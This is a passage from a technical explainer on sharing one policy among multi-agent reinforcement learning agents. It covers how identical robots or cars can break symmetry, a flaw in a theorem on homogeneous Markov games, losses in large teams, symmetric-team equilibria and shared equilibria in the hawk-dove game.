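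The exponential loss comes mostly from this particular reward. At $\theta = 0.5$ all $2^n$ combinations are equally likely, so the shared value is the number of rewarded combinations divided by $2^n$. Kuba and colleagues reward two of them. Suppose the team instead gets 1 whenever exactly half of the agents choose 0, no matter which half. The number of rewarded combinations is then the number of ways to choose $n/2$ agents out of $n$, and the shared value is

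$$\binom{n}{n/2} \Big/ 2^n \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} .$$

| Agents | Shared policy, two rewarded combinations | Shared policy, any even split | Separate policies, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.246 | 1 |
| 100 | $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$ | 0.080 | 1 |

The "any even split" column shows the loss caused by symmetry alone. The agents are interchangeable, and the team loses reward because independent coin tosses rarely split it exactly evenly. This loss grows slowly, and much of it comes from the all-or-nothing reward. If 100 robots choose at random between two bays with 50 places each, an average of about four are left without a place. If the reward fell by 1% for each of those robots, the shared policy would lose only about 4%.

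In the game of Kuba and colleagues, the agents also lack information that the reward depends on, because the policy's input doesn't distinguish one agent from another. With four agents, the choices 0, 0, 1, 1 earn a reward, but if agents 2 and 3 swap choices, the resulting 0, 1, 0, 1 earns nothing. If the agents' types are all equal, the game violates the type symmetry that Vadori and colleagues require. Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the observations, since every agent receives the same raw state instead of a view of the state from its own position.

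One extra bit of input solves the problem for any $n$. If each agent's type is 0 in the first half of the team and 1 in the second half, a shared policy that chooses the action equal to the agent's type always earns 1. Agents within each half still have equal types and act alike, as the game requires. The same bit solves the version that rewards any even split, where the designer can divide the team in half in any way. The example is therefore a better argument against leaving out of the type something that the rules depend on than against sharing weights. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes it as an extreme case that adding the agent's identity would alleviate, though agents can still interfere with one another's learning.

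### How identical agents can separate

An index is the easiest way to make agents in a fixed team act differently, because robot 1 knows its partner is robot 2. But this depends on knowing the partner's number. Suppose any two robots from a fleet of 1,000 may meet at a pair of bays, and each knows only its own number. If odd-numbered robots go left and even-numbered robots go right, two randomly chosen robots go to different bays with probability 500/999, barely better than if each tossed a coin.

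If the robots can read each other's numbers, the one with the lower number can go left and the other right, which always works. Otherwise, each robot can use its own number over several attempts. Every number up to 1,000 fits in ten binary digits. On attempt $k$, a robot goes left if its $k$-th digit is 0 and right if it is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so the robots always separate within ten attempts.

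Different observations can also lead the robots to act differently. Suppose each robot can read only its own battery, and the two charge levels are independent draws from the same distribution. A rule such as "go left if the charge is above 60%" then amounts to a private coin toss, so the robots separate at most half the time. If each robot can read both batteries, the rule "the robot with less charge goes left" works unless the charges are equal. A difference helps most when both robots can observe it and interpret it in the same way. Small differences are hard to use in practice because of measurement errors. If the charges are 50.1% and 50.2%, each robot may conclude that it has less charge, and both will go left.

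Communication alone doesn't separate identical agents. If they have the same history and their messages involve no randomness, they send the same message and their histories stay equal. A public coin toss doesn't help either. The previous section's scheme, in which two robots use a public coin to swap sides, needs each robot to know whether it is robot 1 or robot 2. Without an index, both robots see the same toss, so they still have the same history and the same action probabilities. If each robot instead sends a random number from 1 to 1,000 and the robot with the higher number goes left, they fail only when the numbers are equal, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The randomness has to be private, so two copies of the same program need different random seeds.

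Robots that can't send messages can use their actions in the same way, as long as they get several attempts and remember what happened. Suppose the two robots choose bays every morning. They toss a coin until they end up at different bays, and after that each robot keeps its bay. Each morning until then they succeed with probability 1/2, so the probability that they have separated by morning $k$ is

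$$1 - 2^{-k} .$$

If two robots of the same type each choose left or right with equal probability every morning, the probability that they have gone different ways at least once is 0.5 after one morning, 0.97 after five and 0.999 after ten. On average, they lose one morning by going the same way. Once they have gone different ways, they can act differently under a shared policy without an index, because one remembers going left and the other remembers going right.

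The same applies to the bay game from the first section, where robots that block each other can try again on the next step and the discount factor is 0.9. If both robots toss a fair coin on every step, each robot's expected return $V$ satisfies $V = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.9 \, V$, which gives about 0.91. Separate policies get 1. The robots do slightly better, about 0.92, if each waits with a probability of about 22%, because they also separate when one drives and the other waits. Retrying therefore reduces the loss from 50% to about 8%.

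A shared policy needs both randomness and memory to separate identical agents. If the policy is deterministic and the environment treats the agents alike, they take the same action and observe the same result at every step, so their histories stay equal for the whole game. Retrying takes much longer if the reward depends on which agent does what. If ten agents all toss new coins after every failure, they take about four attempts on average to find an even split, but 512 to find one of the two combinations that Kuba and colleagues reward.

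The same problem arises in networks of identical processors. In 1980, Dana Angluin showed that processors in a ring can't elect a leader if they have no identifying numbers and all run the same deterministic program. To elect a leader, exactly one processor must end up in a special state, but processors that start alike and run in step stay alike. If each processor can toss its own coin and knows how many processors there are, they can elect a leader.

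Goyal and Janssen object that one lucky success doesn't guarantee coordination afterwards. After the robots have separated once, "keep your bay" and "swap bays every morning" are equally good plans, provided both robots follow the same one. If one robot keeps its bay and the other swaps, they block each other the next morning. The past successes fit both plans, so the robots can't infer from them which plan the other is following. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need some existing convention before they can learn a new one. Robots with a shared policy already have such a convention, because they run the same rule, but the objection still applies when robots from different manufacturers meet.

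### Identical self-driving cars

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* that self-driving cars from one company can't take different roles in a symmetric situation because they run identical strategies. They cite two news videos from 2024, each about several cars from one company that got stuck. The Houston television station KHOU 11 reported on cars that caused a brief traffic jam at a narrow intersection in the city's Montrose neighbourhood, and USA TODAY showed Waymo robotaxis honking at one another in a car park.

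The main scenario is a narrow corridor where two cars meet head-on, with one side lane to wait in. One car has to pull in while the other drives through. If both wait, they block each other, and if both drive on, they crash. The cars have no fixed partner, so training them as a pair with assigned roles doesn't help. A rule that gives one car priority also fails if both cars run it and both claim priority.

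Symmetry may have contributed to these jams, but the evidence is thin. Two cars in a car park rarely have identical sensor histories, and belonging to one company doesn't show which part of their software made them stop. Qi and colleagues also claim, in their running example, that identical robots choosing between two charging bays will pick the same bay whatever strategy they adopt. This is true only because they define strategies as deterministic. Robots that toss private coins would choose different bays half the time. Qi and colleagues object that methods that add random disturbances may break safety constraints and don't guarantee a solution. This is a serious problem for cars, because a failed attempt could be a collision.

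Their remedy is to let the cars separate before they commit to an action. Each car keeps a number $z$, which they call its opinion, and updates it continuously in response to the other car's. In the charging-bay example, the two opinions follow

$$\dot z_1 = -3z_1 + 3\tanh\big(3(z_1 - z_2)\big), \qquad \dot z_2 = -3z_2 + 3\tanh\big(3(z_2 - z_1)\big),$$

where $\dot z$ is the rate of change of $z$, and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that keeps its output between $-1$ and 1. After a short waiting period, a robot goes to one bay if its opinion is zero or positive and to the other if it is negative.

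Adding the two equations cancels the $\tanh$ terms, so $z_1 + z_2$ shrinks to zero. Subtracting them gives $\dot u = -3u + 6\tanh(3u)$ for the difference $u = z_1 - z_2$. When $u$ is small, $\tanh(3u)$ is about $3u$, so $\dot u \approx 15u$ and the difference grows exponentially. A gap of 0.001 grows about a thousandfold in half a unit of time. The opinions settle near $+1$ and $-1$, and the robots go to different bays. The same instability makes separate networks diverge during training, but here it acts within a single encounter.

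Each car estimates the other's opinion by checking which of the possible manoeuvres best matches the other car's observed velocity, so the cars don't need to send each other their opinions. If one car starts to slow down, for example, the other becomes more inclined to drive through, which makes the first car more inclined to give way.

Qi and colleagues' method also satisfies the equal-treatment assumption, although they say that conventional strategies lack the ability to break symmetry in this way. The opinion is a form of memory, updated by a fixed rule from what the car observes, so a recurrent shared policy could in principle compute the same thing. If the two opinions start equal and the cars observe exactly the same things, the difference $u$ stays at zero and both cars choose the same action. The method only amplifies an existing difference between the cars, such as sensor noise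 or a slight difference in timing. This is probably enough for real cars, since some difference always exists.

In simulated corridor encounters, Qi and colleagues tested every pairing of four strategies, with 100 runs for each. Two of the strategies commit in advance to one of the two solutions, and pairs of cars using them always succeeded if they committed to the same solution and always failed otherwise. Under a third strategy, a priority rule, a car gives way if the other is closer to the point of conflict. When both cars used this rule, they succeeded in 76% of runs. They failed when they were almost equally close, because noise and delay led them to different conclusions about which was closer. The opinion method succeeded in every run, whichever strategy the other car used.

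In the 100 successful runs in which both cars used the opinion method, the experimenters randomly and independently drew each car's built-in preference for one of the roles. The cars therefore differed by a private random draw before the encounter began, so these runs do not test exact symmetry. They do show that the method can turn such a difference into an agreement on roles, even when the cars' initial preferences conflict.

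Another experiment shows that fixed roles can have drawbacks. Two simulated robot arms had to sort cubes in a shared workspace. They completed the task in 3 of 20 trials with the coupling between their opinions removed, and in 11 with one arm as a permanent leader. A permanent leader breaks the symmetry in the same way as an index does, but the follower has to yield even when it is in a better position to go first, and it waits forever if the leader gets stuck. With the opinion method, the arms succeeded in all 20 trials, and the arm that passed above the other on the first crossing passed below it on the second.

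The method currently works for two agents and binary choices. Qi and colleagues simulated a fleet of ten cars, all of which reached their destinations, but they assumed that each car meets at most one other at a time. When three or more agents meet, their opinions may not settle into complementary roles. The agents also need to agree in advance on which combinations of actions are acceptable and how to respond to each other's opinions. Qi and colleagues compare this shared knowledge to the traffic conventions that human drivers learn.

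## When sharing one policy loses nothing

Two identical robots that have one attempt to reach different bays lose half their reward because they share a policy. In many other tasks, identical robots can share a policy without losing reward, since they rarely face identical situations. If one robot stands near the left bay and the other near the right, the rule "go to the nearer bay" sends them to different bays. Chen and colleagues tried to describe exactly the games in which sharing loses no reward, and called them homogeneous Markov games.

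### Three conditions and a theorem

In a homogeneous Markov game, $N$ cooperating agents maximise the average of their rewards, and the game meets three conditions:

1. All agents have the same set of actions. The state is a list of local states, one per agent, $s = (s^1, \dots, s^N)$, and every local state comes from the same set.
2. Relabelling the agents doesn't change the rules. If $M$ reorders a list, then $P(Ms' \mid Ms, Ma) = P(s' \mid s, a)$ and $R(Ms, Ma) = M R(s, a)$, where $P$ is the transition probability and $R$ lists the agents' rewards.
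3. Each agent $i$ has a function $o^i$ that turns the whole state into its own view. The function is a bijection, meaning that each state gives a different view, so the agent can recover the full state from it. The views also follow the agents when they trade places: $(o^1(Ms), \dots, o^N(Ms)) = M(o^1(s), \dots, o^N(s))$.

The theorem of Chen and colleagues states that in such a game the best shared policy earns as much as the best separate policies:

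$$\max_{\pi^1, \dots, \pi^N} J(\pi^1, \dots, \pi^N) \;=\; \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \dots, \pi) .$$

On the left, each agent has its own policy, which takes the state as input. On the right, all agents share one policy, which takes the acting agent's view as input.

Their main example is cooperative navigation, a simulated task in which $N$ agents on a plane must cover $N$ landmarks without colliding. An agent's local state contains its position, its velocity and the positions of the landmarks, and its action changes its velocity. The same physics applies to every agent, so the first two conditions hold.

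The third condition is why agents need observations from their own viewpoint. Suppose the agents move along a line with landmarks at 0 and 1, agent 1 is at 0.2 and agent 2 is at 0.5. Agent 1 should take the landmark at 0 and agent 2 the one at 1. If the network receives the raw state, its input is (0.2, 0.5) for both agents, so it has to give both the same action probabilities. Now let each agent's input be its own position followed by the other's position relative to it. Agent 1's input is then (0.2, +0.3) and agent 2's is (0.5, −0.3), and one rule works for both: an agent takes the left landmark if the other agent is to its right, and the right landmark otherwise.

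Chen and colleagues list further examples, including StarCraft teams of one kind of unit, basketball teams and fleets of identical drones. They exclude a version of cooperative navigation in which half the agents are small and fast and the other half big and slow, because swapping a fast agent with a slow one changes what happens next. But if the local state includes each agent's size and top speed, a swap moves those along with the position, and the second condition holds again. Type symmetry allows for differences between agents in the same way.

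### The proof, and where it breaks

The proof swaps two agents. Take any state $s$ and let $M$ exchange agents $i$ and $j$, so that in $Ms$ agent $j$ is where agent $i$ was. Since the rules ignore labels, whatever was best for $i$ in $s$ is best for $j$ in $Ms$. Chen and colleagues therefore pick optimal separate policies with

$$\pi^i(\cdot \mid s) = \pi^j(\cdot \mid Ms) .$$

By the third condition, $o^i(s) = o^j(Ms)$, so agent $i$'s view in $s$ is the same as agent $j$'s view in $Ms$. In the example on the line, agent 2 is at 0.2 after the swap and has the view (0.2, +0.3), which was agent 1's view before the swap. The two agents therefore have the same action probabilities for the same view. This holds for every state and every pair of agents, so all the policies are the same function of the view, and the agents can share one policy.

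The argument assumes that optimal policies with this property exist, but they may not if there is a tied state $s$, where agents $i$ and $j$ have equal local states. Swapping the two agents leaves $s$ unchanged, so $Ms = s$ and the equation becomes $\pi^i(\cdot \mid s) = \pi^j(\cdot \mid s)$. The agents must then have the same action distribution in $s$, even if different distributions would be better.

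The bay game with one attempt shows that the gap matters. We can model it with a single state, in which both robots have the same local state. The robots have the same action set, and swapping them along with their choices leaves the team reward unchanged. Because there is only one state, each robot's view is a bijection from states to views, and swapping the robots swaps their views. All three conditions hold, yet separate policies earn 1 and the best shared policy earns 1/2, so the theorem is false as stated.

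Chen and colleagues say their definition excludes the larger game of Kuba and colleagues because of the raw state. But the game has only one state, so the raw state and an agent's own view are the same. Their version instead fails the definition because it rewards only one of the two assignments, whereas the original two-agent version rewards both and meets the definition.

A theorem about swapping agents had already included the missing condition two decades earlier. Qi and colleagues credit it to *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes* (Zinkevich and Balch, 2001). By their account, the theorem shows that identical strategies exist when the two agents are never in the same state. They define identical strategies as ones that choose the same action from each agent's own first-person view.

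With that condition added, the swapping argument works. We can group states that differ only in the agents' labels, choose an optimal joint action for one state in each group, and relabel it for the others. If no two agents tie, every relabelling gives a different state, so no state is assigned two different joint actions. Ties are also harmless if some optimal joint action gives the tied agents the same action, as when two robots in the same spot should both drive north.

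In cooperative navigation, the agents start at random points on a continuous plane, so exact ties have probability zero. Ties also don't occur in the example Chen and colleagues use to illustrate their proof, because its three agents always occupy different positions. Ties are more likely in grid worlds where two agents can stand on the same square and in games where all agents start from one place.

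Near-ties cause a practical problem that the theorem does not cover. On the line, the best action jumps from "left landmark" to "right landmark" as the other agent's relative position passes through zero. Near zero, sensor errors can send both agents to the same landmark, as with the nearly equal battery charges. A neural network also has to approximate the jump with a steep slope, and in the middle of that slope both agents choose almost at random. Adding an index to the local state removes both exact ties and near-ties, but the policy then has to learn what each index should do.

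### What an agent's view has to contain

The third condition has a second flaw, which appears with three or more agents. Let $M$ exchange agents 2 and 3. Agent 1 keeps its label, so the rule that views follow the agents gives $o^1(Ms) = o^1(s)$. Since $o^1$ is a bijection, $Ms = s$, so agents 2 and 3 must always have equal local states. Taken literally, the condition implies that no interesting game with three or more agents is homogeneous, including cooperative navigation.

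This is easy to fix by having each agent's view reveal everything except the other agents' labels. In cooperative navigation, the view would list the other agents' relative positions in an order that doesn't depend on their labels, such as nearest first. Two states that differ only in which teammate is where then give the same view, as they should, since the agent has no reason to act differently in them. The argument about groups of states then holds without changes.

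*MASkillBlender* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) changes the condition in another way. It trains simulated humanoid robots to move objects together, using one shared policy that blends ready-made skills such as walking, reaching and squatting. Its definition of a homogeneous game requires only that the observation function be surjective, meaning that every view in the common set occurs in some state. That removes the contradiction, but it also lets the view leave out almost anything. Suppose one robot always starts in the north, the other always starts in the south, and each has a blank view. The local states never tie and the blank view is surjective, yet a shared policy receives the same input from both robots and can't reliably send them to different bays.

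Hu and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' result as theoretical support for giving all their humanoids one policy. The result does not cover this setting, because each humanoid observes only its own body and its own goal. The shared policy still performed well in their simulations. One likely reason is that the humanoids can have different goals, in which case the policy can condition on the goal as it would on an agent type.

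They also use the symmetry to enlarge the training data, adding copies of each simulator sample in which the humanoids have changed places. They prove that each copy gives exactly the same policy gradient as the original, so the copies can't bias training. But the copies also add nothing to the gradient, at least when the value estimates are exact. Any gain in practice presumably comes from the critic, which has to learn from data that the order of the humanoids doesn't matter.

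### Alike in the rules, alike in the solution

The word "homogeneous" covers two different properties. Agents are weakly homogeneous if exchanging their policies merely exchanges their expected returns. For two agents and any policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, this means

$$U_1(\pi, \pi') = U_2(\pi', \pi) ,$$

where $U_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return. They are strongly homogeneous if, in addition, an optimal joint policy gives every agent the same policy. Only the strong property makes sharing free. Robots at two bays are weakly homogeneous, because it makes no difference which of them goes left, but no optimal solution has them behave identically.

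Strong homogeneity depends on what the agents observe as well as on the task. Suppose two agents start at independent random points and must reach two different landmarks. If each observes only its own position relative to the landmarks, like the robots that could read only their own batteries, their first choices under a shared policy differ at most half the time. If each also observes the other's position, one policy works for both. The agents are weakly homogeneous in the first case and, apart from ties, strongly homogeneous in the second.

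*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) defines the weak property precisely for games with private observations. Two agents belong to the same structural type if some relabelling maps one to the other and, for every set of separate policies, the values of all agents in all situations move with the labels. A game is structurally homogeneous if it has only one such type. Wang and Lawry use a separate term, equivariance, for whether a particular policy treats the agents alike. The bay game is structurally homogeneous, but its best policies are not equivariant.

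Wang and Lawry's relabelling may rename states, actions and observations as well as agents, so two robots that face each other can count as the same type even though one robot's "left" is the other's "right". A shared network benefits from this similarity only if the designer applies the renaming to its inputs and outputs, or the network learns to do so. Wang and Lawry also show that a common reward does not make agents alike. A fast and a slow robot can earn the same team reward for every outcome, but swapping their policies will still change how much the team earns.

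### Why large teams lose little

Ties are most frequent in large teams of identical agents, but there they often cost the least. Suppose $n$ identical robots each choose one of two charging areas, $f$ is the fraction that choose the first, and the team's reward is

$$1 - 4\left(f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 .$$

An even split earns 1, and putting every robot in one area earns 0. Separate policies achieve the even split when $n$ is even. Under a shared policy, identical robots do best by each tossing a fair coin. The fraction $f$ then has mean 1/2 and variance $1/(4n)$, so the expected reward is $1 - 1/n$. This is 0.5 for two robots, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for 100.

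The same reasoning applies whenever the reward depends only on $f$ and changes smoothly with it. Take any separate policies, in which robot $i$ chooses the first area with probability $p_i$, and replace them all by one shared policy with the average probability $\bar p$. The expected value of $f$ stays the same. Its variance rises from

$$\frac{\bar p (1 - \bar p) - v}{n} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{\bar p (1 - \bar p)}{n} ,$$

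where $v$ is the variance of the $p_i$ across robots. Because $v$ is at most 1/4, the variance grows by at most $1/(4n)$. If the second derivative of the reward never exceeds $C$ in size, the switch to a shared policy costs at most $C/(4n)$. So one policy for everybody does nearly as well as any assignment of roles, and in the limit of infinitely many robots it does exactly as well.

How fast the loss shrinks as the team grows depends on the shape of the reward near the best split. With 100 robots, a shared policy loses 1% of the smooth reward above. It loses about 4% of the previous section's reward, which falls by 1% for each robot without a place. That reward has a kink at the even split, so the loss shrinks in proportion to the typical deviation from an even split, which as a fraction of the team falls only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. When the reward is all-or-nothing for an exactly even split,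 the shared policy loses 92%.

With several classes of agent, the size of each class matters more than the size of the team. Suppose 90 couriers and 10 glass carriers each have to split evenly between two areas, the policy receives the class as its type, and the team's reward is the average of the two classes' rewards. The couriers lose 1/90 and the glass carriers lose 1/10, so the team loses about 5.6%, and the glass carriers account for 90% of that loss.

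Models in which each agent responds only to such overall statistics are called mean-field models. According to Chen and colleagues, these models provided the only theoretical justification for parameter sharing before the theorem on homogeneous games. Mean-field arguments work even when agents are tied, but their results are only approximate for finite teams, whereas the swapping argument is exact for teams of any size, provided that tied agents never need to act differently. In games with many steps, a mean-field argument also requires the next state to vary smoothly with the fractions, because otherwise a small imbalance at one step can grow into a large one later.

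### When no single agent can do better

Even where sharing loses reward, the best shared policy is stable against changes by a single player. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) studied games in which all players receive the same payoff and interchangeable players must use the same strategy. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, they proved that every locally optimal shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium. In other words, if no small change made by all interchangeable players together can improve a shared strategy, then no single player can raise the payoff by switching to any other strategy, however different.

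The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player can gain $\Delta$ by switching to action $a$, and let all $m$ interchangeable players switch to $a$ independently, each with a small probability $\varepsilon$. With $m = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, exactly one player switches about 1% of the time, and two or more switch about 0.0045% of the time. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, cases with several switches become negligible compared with cases with one, so the payoff changes by roughly $m \varepsilon \Delta$. This is positive, so a small shared change improves the payoff, which contradicts the assumption that the strategy was a local optimum.

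In the bay game, the local optimum is for both robots to toss fair coins. If robot 2 tosses a coin, robot 1 succeeds half the time whatever it does. A designer who suspects that sharing is hurting the team might therefore train one robot's network alone, find no improvement and wrongly conclude that the shared policy is as good as any. Emmons and colleagues point out that at least two agents have to change at once to improve the result. For example, if robot 1 goes left with probability 0.6 and robot 2 with probability 0.4, they succeed 52% of the time.

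The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose two self-driving taxis must choose between two groups of passengers, each large enough to need both taxis. If each taxi tosses a fair coin to choose, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it is the worst shared strategy, because the payoff rises if both taxis become equally more likely to choose the same group.

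A second theorem covers cases where several agents change their strategies at once, each in its own direction. In non-degenerate games, a shared local optimum remains a local optimum among separate strategies if and only if it is deterministic. Roughly, a game is non-degenerate if randomising makes a difference in every equilibrium that uses it, and at most one player is indifferent between actions in any deterministic equilibrium. So coin tossing at the bays is unstable, as the change to 0.6 and 0.4 shows.

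Emmons and colleagues give an example in which a deterministic solution is stable but not optimal. Ten robots each choose action a, b or c. The team earns 1 if all choose a, $1 + \varepsilon$ if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. Separate policies can reach $1 + \varepsilon$. A shared policy that aims for this reward does best by choosing b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, but it succeeds only 39% of the time. For small $\varepsilon$, the best shared policy is therefore for every robot to choose a. This earns only $\varepsilon$ less than the best separate policies, but no small change to the robots' policies improves it.

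One way to combine shared and separate policies is to train a shared network, give each agent its own copy, and continue training. If the shared policy relies on randomness, small differences between the copies can raise the reward, and further training can amplify those differences. If the shared policy is deterministic, usually no small change to the copies raises the reward at first, so the agents may not find a better division of roles even when one exists.

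To estimate how often each case arises, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. They searched for the best shared strategy with 20 optimisation runs per game. In games with random payoffs, the best strategy found was randomised, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases. In games where the highest payoffs go to players who all choose the same action, it was always deterministic. These percentages suggest that instability isn't rare, but they don't show how common it is in robotics, because real tasks are neither random tables nor pure matching games.

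The theorems treat a strategy as a probability distribution over complete plans for the whole game, and the proof requires moving a tiny probability onto any one plan. A neural network with limited memory can't always do that. Neither can a policy that draws a steering angle from a bell curve, because changing the curve shifts the probability of many actions together. For such policies, the result can serve as a guide but isn't guaranteed to hold.

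Sharing one policy can also lose nothing when agents have different types. If every agent draws its type and starting position from the same distribution, the agents are interchangeable when the designer chooses the policy, even though they will differ once the episode begins. Emmons and colleagues call this the veil of ignorance, after the philosophical idea of choosing rules before knowing one's place under them. Vadori and colleagues describe such agents as having the same supertype.

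Identical payoffs are the more restrictive assumption. If the agents' payoffs differ by at most $\varepsilon$, a shared local optimum is still close to an equilibrium, in that no agent can gain more than $k\varepsilon$ by deviating alone, where $k$ depends on the game. When payoffs differ by more, the bound is too loose to be useful.

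## What sharing converges to when agents have different goals

The theorems of Emmons and colleagues apply only to agents with identical or nearly identical payoffs. This excludes competing dealers and charging robots that are each rewarded only for their own docking. When agents have different goals, a shared network still gets a single update per batch, but that update does not in general raise the agents' average return.

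### What the pooled update improves

Let $V_i(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be agent $i$'s expected return when it uses policy $\pi_1$ and all the other agents use $\pi_2$. During training every agent uses $\pi_\theta$, so agent $i$'s expected return is $V_i(\pi_\theta, \pi_\theta)$. A small change in the weights $\theta$ then affects this return by changing both how agent $i$ acts and how the other agents act.

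The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's probabilities and the probabilities of every agent's actions. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's part drops out because it doesn't depend on $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\text{episode}) = S_1 + \dots + S_n, \qquad S_j = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(j)} \mid h_t^{(j)}, \lambda_j\big).$$

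The full derivative of agent $i$'s return is therefore $\mathbb{E}[G_i (S_1 + \dots + S_n)]$, where $G_i$ is the return. But policy-gradient learning credits agent $i$'s return only to agent $i$'s own actions, so agent $i$ contributes $g_i = \mathbb{E}[G_i S_i]$. This is the derivative we would get by freezing everyone else's policy, written $\nabla_1 V_i(\pi_\theta, \pi_\theta)$, where $\nabla_1$ means that only the first policy varies. Vadori and colleagues average this over the agents and get

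$$\nabla^{\text{shared}} = \nabla_1 \hat V(\pi_\theta, \pi_\theta), \qquad \hat V(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n V_i(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

$\hat V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the expected return of an agent picked at random who uses $\pi_1$ while all the others use $\pi_2$. Each update starts with all agents on the current policy, finds a small change that would help a randomly picked agent if nobody else changed, and then gives the new policy to everybody. Using the experience of all $n$ agents makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change its expected value. Giving everybody the new policy can undo the improvement, because the update assumes that the other agents' policies stay fixed.

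A common team reward changes this. Suppose the designer adds up all the agents' rewards and gives the sum to each of them. The pooled update is then

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[(G_1 + \dots + G_n)\, S_i\big] = \nabla_\theta \hat V(\pi_\theta, \pi_\theta) = \nabla_1 \hat V + \nabla_2 \hat V,$$

which is the slope of the average return. The additional term $\nabla_2 \hat V$ measures how the randomly chosen agent fares when the others change. If the agents had identical payoffs to begin with, both updates point in the same direction, which is why the distinction did not matter for the single-attempt bay game with its team reward.

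### Hawk and dove

Two agents contest something worth 2. Each plays hawk, which means fighting for it, or dove, which means giving way. An agent's payoff depends on both choices:

| | The other plays hawk | The other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Give both agents the same type and no index. If one plays hawk with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the first agent's expected payoff is

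$$\hat V(p, q) = 1 + p - q - 2pq .$$

The slope of an agent's expected payoff in its own probability $p$ of playing hawk is $1 - 2q$, where $q$ is the other agent's probability of playing hawk. Under a shared policy $q = p$, so the update is proportional to $1 - 2p$. Training raises $p$ when it is below 0.5 and lowers it when it is above, so $p$ settles at 0.5, where each agent's expected payoff is 0.5.

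With the summed reward, training instead does gradient ascent on $\hat V(p,p) = 1 - 2p^2$. The slope is $-4p$, so the agents end up as doves and earn 1 each. At $p = 0.25$, the update is $+0.5$ with individual rewards, because a single agent would gain by being more hawkish, and $-1$ with the summed reward, because both lose if both become more hawkish.

Which result is better depends on the purpose. A designer who owns both agents and cares about their total payoff should prefer the doves. Someone simulating rival firms probably shouldn't, because a firm facing a dove could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by switching to hawk. The cooperation in the simulation would be a product of the training method.

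The game has two more equilibria, in which one agent plays hawk and the other plays dove. The hawk gets 2 and would get 1 as a dove, while the dove gets 0 and would get −1 as a hawk. The average payoff is 1, compared with 0.5 when both agents play hawk half the time, but agents with equal types and no index cannot reach these equilibria. Equal treatment therefore lowers the average payoff by 0.5 per agent, but it raises the expected payoff of the agent that would otherwise play dove from 0 to 0.5.

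If the network receives an agent index, it can hold a separate probability for each agent. Small differences between the two probabilities then grow, as they do for separate networks in the bay game, until one agent always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. Which agent becomes the hawk depends on the random initial weights. Both agents playing each strategy half the time is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one. A game may have several equilibria, and learning has to end up at one of them. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) discusses this difficulty under its usual name, equilibrium selection.

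### The shared equilibrium

Vadori and colleagues call a policy $\pi^*$ a shared equilibrium if no policy does better for a randomly chosen agent while the rest stay on $\pi^*$:

$$\hat V(\pi, \pi^*) \le \hat V(\pi^*, \pi^*) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi .$$

In an $\varepsilon$-shared equilibrium, the randomly chosen agent can gain at most $\varepsilon$.

The definition is based on an abstract game between two players, who are not among the $n$ agents. Each player submits a complete policy. If they submit $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the first receives $\hat V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and the second receives $\hat V(\pi_2, \pi_1)$. A policy is a shared equilibrium if, when both players submit it, neither can gain by switching to another. Vadori and colleagues compare this to a contest between chess programs in which a coin toss decides who plays white. White and black need different play, so a good program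 has to handle both, much as a shared policy has to handle every type.

One reviewer of the 2020 paper doubted that this game is symmetric, since agents with different supertypes (the distributions from which their types are drawn) earn different returns. The original game needn't be symmetric, but the researchers replied to the NeurIPS reviewers that the abstract game is symmetric by construction. With ten dealers, the first player's payoff, $\hat V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, is for one dealer using $\pi_1$ among nine using $\pi_2$. The second player's payoff, $\hat V(\pi_2, \pi_1)$, comes from a different imagined market, with one dealer using $\pi_2$ among nine using $\pi_1$.

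The paper calls a shared equilibrium a "pure strategy" equilibrium, which another reviewer found misleading. In the abstract game, a policy counts as one pure strategy even if it chooses actions at random, as when it plays hawk half the time.

### With an index, these are the Nash equilibria

If each agent's type is its index and the policy has separate weights for each index, the shared policy is a list $(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ with one policy per agent. The pooled update then reduces to independent policy gradient, in which each agent improves its own policy, with the step size divided by $n$. The shared policy is a shared equilibrium exactly when the list is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. We write $V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for agent $i$'s return when the others use their own entries in the list.

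Every Nash equilibrium is a shared equilibrium. Suppose the list were not a shared equilibrium. Then there is another list $(\tilde\pi_1, \dots, \tilde\pi_n)$ with

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \Big[ V_i(\tilde\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \Big] > 0 .$$

A positive sum has at least one positive term, so at least one agent gains by deviating alone. The original list was therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

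Conversely, suppose the list is not a Nash equilibrium, so some agent $j$ gains by switching to $\eta$. If we replace only the $j$-th entry with $\eta$, agent $j$'s term in the sum above is positive and every other term is zero. A randomly chosen agent therefore gains on average, so the list is not a shared equilibrium either.

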